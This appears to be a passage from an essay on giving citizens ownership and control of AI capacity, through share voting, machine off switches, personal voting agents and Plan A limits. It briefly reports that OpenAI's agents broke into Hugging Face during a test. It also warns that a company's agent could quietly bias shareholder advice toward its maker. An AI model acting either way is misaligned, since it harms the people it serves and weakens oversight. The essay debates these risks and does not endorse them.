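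In 2025 the fund followed the board's recommendation on 94% of resolutions, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Long-term value*. That figure makes the fund look more passive than it is, because many resolutions are routine. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Our voting* describes a year in which the fund voted against the board on only 5% of proposals, but did so at least once at around a third of meetings.

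Even an owner as large as Norway's wealth fund often loses shareholder votes. The fund opposed Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla, potentially worth $1 trillion, but shareholders approved it in November 2025. The fund then said it would vote against the package again on 3 December 2026, in a mostly nonbinding vote, as The News International reported in *Norway’s wealth fund set to vote against Musk’s Tesla pay package again* (2026). In September, Nike's shareholders rejected a climate disclosure proposal that the fund had backed (Kaye, *Nike shareholders reject climate proposal backed by Norway wealth fund*, 2026). The fund could not win at a company whose founder holds most of the votes, even if every other shareholder joined it.

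Norwegians have much less influence over the fund than the fund has over companies. The fund supported 73 sustainability proposals from shareholders in 2025, down from 160 the year before (IPE, 2026). Its manager said markets had become more polarised on green issues. The Norwegian environmental group Future in Our Hands examined 23 of the fund's votes at oil and gas companies and argued that they fell short of the fund's own climate commitments (ESG News' *Norway Wealth Fund Faces NGO Scrutiny Over Climate Voting Record*). A Norwegian who agrees with that criticism cannot withdraw her $390,000 or vote it differently. She can complain, or vote for a party that promises to change the fund's instructions.

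A state fund still gives people some control. Norway's parliament sets the fund's mandate, and a government that ignored public opinion about it could lose an election.

### Switching the machines off

A shareholders' vote is useful only if the people in charge respect the result. In case they don't, Trammell and Ho offer a deliberately extreme option, an off switch that would let owners stop their machines as strikers stop work.

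A strike puts pressure on an employer who needs the work. Similarly, citizens who switched off their machines would put pressure on a government or a large company only if it needed what those machines produced. If citizens owned a tenth of a country's machines and a few companies owned the rest, those companies could probably do without the citizens' tenth. Being able to switch off their machines would therefore give citizens much more leverage if they already owned a large part of the economy.

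Ana would also lose money by using it. If she lived on $20,000 a year from her machines, each month of stoppage would cost her about $1,670. Trade unions built up strike funds because their members faced the same difficulty, and holders without savings would need similar funds.

The harder problem is how many owners must agree to stop a shared machine. If a data centre earned $10 million a year for 10,000 equal owners, each would receive $1,000. If any one of them could stop it, a month's stoppage would cost the group about $833,000 but cost the owner who stopped it only $83. She could demand $50,000 to leave it running, and the others would lose less by paying her than by refusing. If she succeeded, other owners would have reason to try the same thing.

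The data centre would be unreliable even if nobody were greedy. If each owner had a one-in-a-million chance of stopping it on any given day, out of anger or by mistake, it would stop three or four times a year.

The legal scholar Michael Heller described the general problem in *The Tragedy of the Anticommons* (1998). He had noticed that many Moscow shops stood empty after the fall of communism while traders sold goods from metal kiosks on the pavement outside. Different people and agencies held the rights to sell, lease or occupy each shop, and any of them could block its use. Heller called such property an anticommons. It goes to waste because too many people can stop others from using it, whereas a commons wears out because too many people can use it.

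Requiring a majority would prevent one owner from extorting the rest, but it would make the threat slow and uncertain. At least 5,001 of the 10,000 owners would have to agree, and if they took part at the same rate as American retail shareholders, only about 1,100 would respond. Organisers would have to find the others and persuade them to give up income. Unlike factory workers, who saw one another every day, the owners of a data centre might live in different cities and never meet. The delay would give a hostile government time to arrest the organisers or arrange other supplies.

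A lower threshold would make the threat faster and more credible, but it would also let a smaller group use it. If 5% of the owners were enough, 500 well-organised people could stop the machine against the wishes of the other 9,500. No threshold removes both dangers, so the leverage would depend on something like a union that could get many owners to act together and restrain the few who wanted to act alone.

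The stakes would be highest for the critical infrastructure that Trammell and Ho warn about. Unlike a strike, the destruction of a power station can't be reversed the next morning. Many countries restrict strikes in essential services, and they would have at least as much reason to exempt hospitals and water systems from off switches. But a government most needs these machines, so exempting them would remove much of the leverage the switch was meant to provide.

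The AI Kill Switch Act, which American legislators introduced in July 2026, would require companies to be able to shut down misbehaving models, according to Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*. That could make AI safer, but it would give Ana no leverage over the company, because the company would control the switch.

### Voting through an AI agent

AI might solve the problem of the 200-page document. In Meta's essay, Zuckerberg promises everyone a personal agent that understands their goals and works for them around the clock. Such an agent could read every resolution at every company Ana partly owned, vote as she would have voted, and ask her only about the few difficult decisions. In the formula, this would reduce C, the cost of voting, to almost nothing.

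An agent that could apply Ana's instructions to every ballot would improve on what small investors have now. Brav and colleagues note that institutions can give standing instructions on how to vote their shares, but retail investors have to decide each item separately. The agent could also help holders find others who agreed with them, which would make it easier to organise a shutdown or a shareholder revolt.

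The agent may come from a company with an interest in the result. Suppose Ana owns shares in Meta and uses Meta's agent, and the directors ask shareholders to approve a much larger pay package for themselves. If the agent recommends approval, she cannot easily tell whether the recommendation is based on her interests or Meta's.

Zuckerberg answers that an agent should share its user's goals rather than the company's, within "important legal and safety boundaries". He argues that people won't adopt agents that act against them, so companies have a commercial reason to make them loyal. This argument is persuasive for mistakes that people notice. Ana will find out the same evening if her agent orders the wrong groceries, but she may never find out if it gives her slightly biased advice on one vote in a hundred. Norway's fund sides with boards 94% of the time for its own reasons, so an agent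 that nearly always sided with them would not look suspicious.

A popular agent could also concentrate votes. If 11% of holders voted for themselves and another 40% let the same company's agent decide everything for them, that agent would cast 78% of the votes. The company would gain this control without buying people out, as the managers of Czech investment funds did. Even a loyal agent could concentrate votes if it treated unclear instructions the same way for everybody.

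Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg’s AI Future* objects to Meta's plan on the grounds that "access is not power". It argues that an agent from one of the world's largest platforms does not give its user personal control over AI. Shimabukuro (2026) describes a related response from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who has long argued for decentralised AI and who distinguished a balance of power among a system's users from a balance of power over the system itself. Ana and her landlord might have equally good agents while Meta kept control of both.

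Privacy matters too, because a company that could read its users' conversations might learn how its shareholders planned to vote. Meta AI's policies in August allowed the company to train on nearly every interaction, although it had recently added an incognito mode (Axios' *Zuckerberg*). Zuckerberg has promised a fully private mode that even Meta could not see into.

Ana could use an agent from one of Meta's rivals to vote her Meta shares, but the rival might gain if Meta made bad decisions. An open model running on her own computer would be safer, because its developer could not watch her or change the model later, though it could still have biases from its training. She could have an agent compare the advice of several agents from unconnected developers, which would probably reveal the clearest cases of favouritism.

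### Whether spreading powerful AI makes people safer

Giving people control over AI capacity also gives them its abilities. Zuckerberg thinks this would make the world safer. He argues that people disagree too much about values for any single superintelligence to be good for everyone, and that competing people and institutions keep one another in check. He reasons that someone with the only superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use theirs to find and repair the weaknesses first. He thinks the most dangerous course is for laboratories to build powerful models and keep them for themselves.

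This argument works best where one person's AI can cancel out another's, as when good lawyers on opposite sides of a case offset each other. But if someone uses AI to make a dangerous virus, it doesn't help that other people could have made one too. If 300 million people had that ability and one in ten million wanted to misuse it, there would be 30 people to worry about. Platformer criticises Zuckerberg on this point for never explaining how his approach would handle a harm that society cannot learn from and correct, such as an engineered pandemic.

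To address biological weapons, Zuckerberg would restrict dangerous materials rather than knowledge, speed up the development of cures, and change course if examples of harm began to appear. He adds that such attacks have been possible for decades but rare. Their rarity is some reassurance about past technology, but waiting for examples is a poor plan if the first attack could kill millions.

During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Zuckerberg notes that Hugging Face used widely available open models to repair its systems, which supports his view that defenders need access. Platformer instead treats the attack as evidence that companies cannot yet reliably restrain their most advanced agents, and so should not rush to give them to everybody.

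Zuckerberg's essay also contains two admissions that weaken the case for individual control. He says the police and the military should always have more AI resources than the people they protect the public from, so personal agents would not put Ana on equal terms with the state. He also accepts that an AI system able to improve itself might use its computing power a hundred times more efficiently and overtake everyone else combined. To prevent this, he proposes that companies such as Meta devote most of their computing power to people's own goals, but individuals would have no way to enforce that promise.

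Plan A proposes that the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, on the view that dangerous capabilities need common limits. Both countries would raise a ceiling on AI capabilities at the same pace, and everyone in the world could use the systems below it, according to Astral Codex Ten. Progress would pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts while researchers worked out how to make more powerful systems safe.

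Both sides object to concentrated control of AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, calls an AI monopoly or oligopoly terrible in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). He expects the limits, together with Plan A's open research, to help spread power, because a leading company could not race far ahead of others. Zuckerberg expects limits to put decisions about AI in fewer hands.

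Zuckerberg's worry partly applies even to Plan A. The United States and China would set the limits, and Astral Codex Ten describes the other countries as observers that don't really vote. The limits might also fail, since Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt the plan. Still, wide ownership cannot by itself deal with capabilities that a single person could use to cause a disaster, so the case for common limits is stronger there. There is much less reason to restrict Ana's use of AI for ordinary legal advice, bookkeeping or voting.

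### What a claim is worth under common limits

A government can limit AI without taking away anyone's income from it. A landowner who is not allowed to build a chemical works on her field can still rent it to a farmer, and Ana could still receive her share of what a data centre earned from permitted work. Her income might even rise if limits on new chips made existing ones scarce, as Plan A's permits would.

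Her right to use the machines would shrink, but she might not notice, because a system as capable as the best human experts could do anything she was likely to ask of it. A machine at home might also lose some of its independence. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A suggests that if production of consumer hardware were heading for about twice its current level, governments might have to cap it or redesign the chips so that nobody could train AI on them.

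A small holder's biggest loss would be leverage. A government that inspected every large data centre and decided what each could run would be unlikely to let citizens shut one down in protest. In the Plan A scenario, only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37, so few people could strike either. Citizens would depend on elections and on competition among AI companies to protect the dividend.

Much depends on whether the limits are general. A rule that nobody may train a model above a certain size applies equally to Ana and everyone else, so officials cannot use it to punish her. If officials had to approve each person's uses, they would have the kind of power over her that ownership was supposed to prevent.

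Common limits could also put the asset itself at risk. Kokotajlo wants data centres built after the agreement to be destroyed if it breaks down, so that countries could not use the extra computing power to race towards superintelligence. If Ana's claim covered one of those buildings, a dispute between two governments could end her claim, however carefully she and the other holders had voted.
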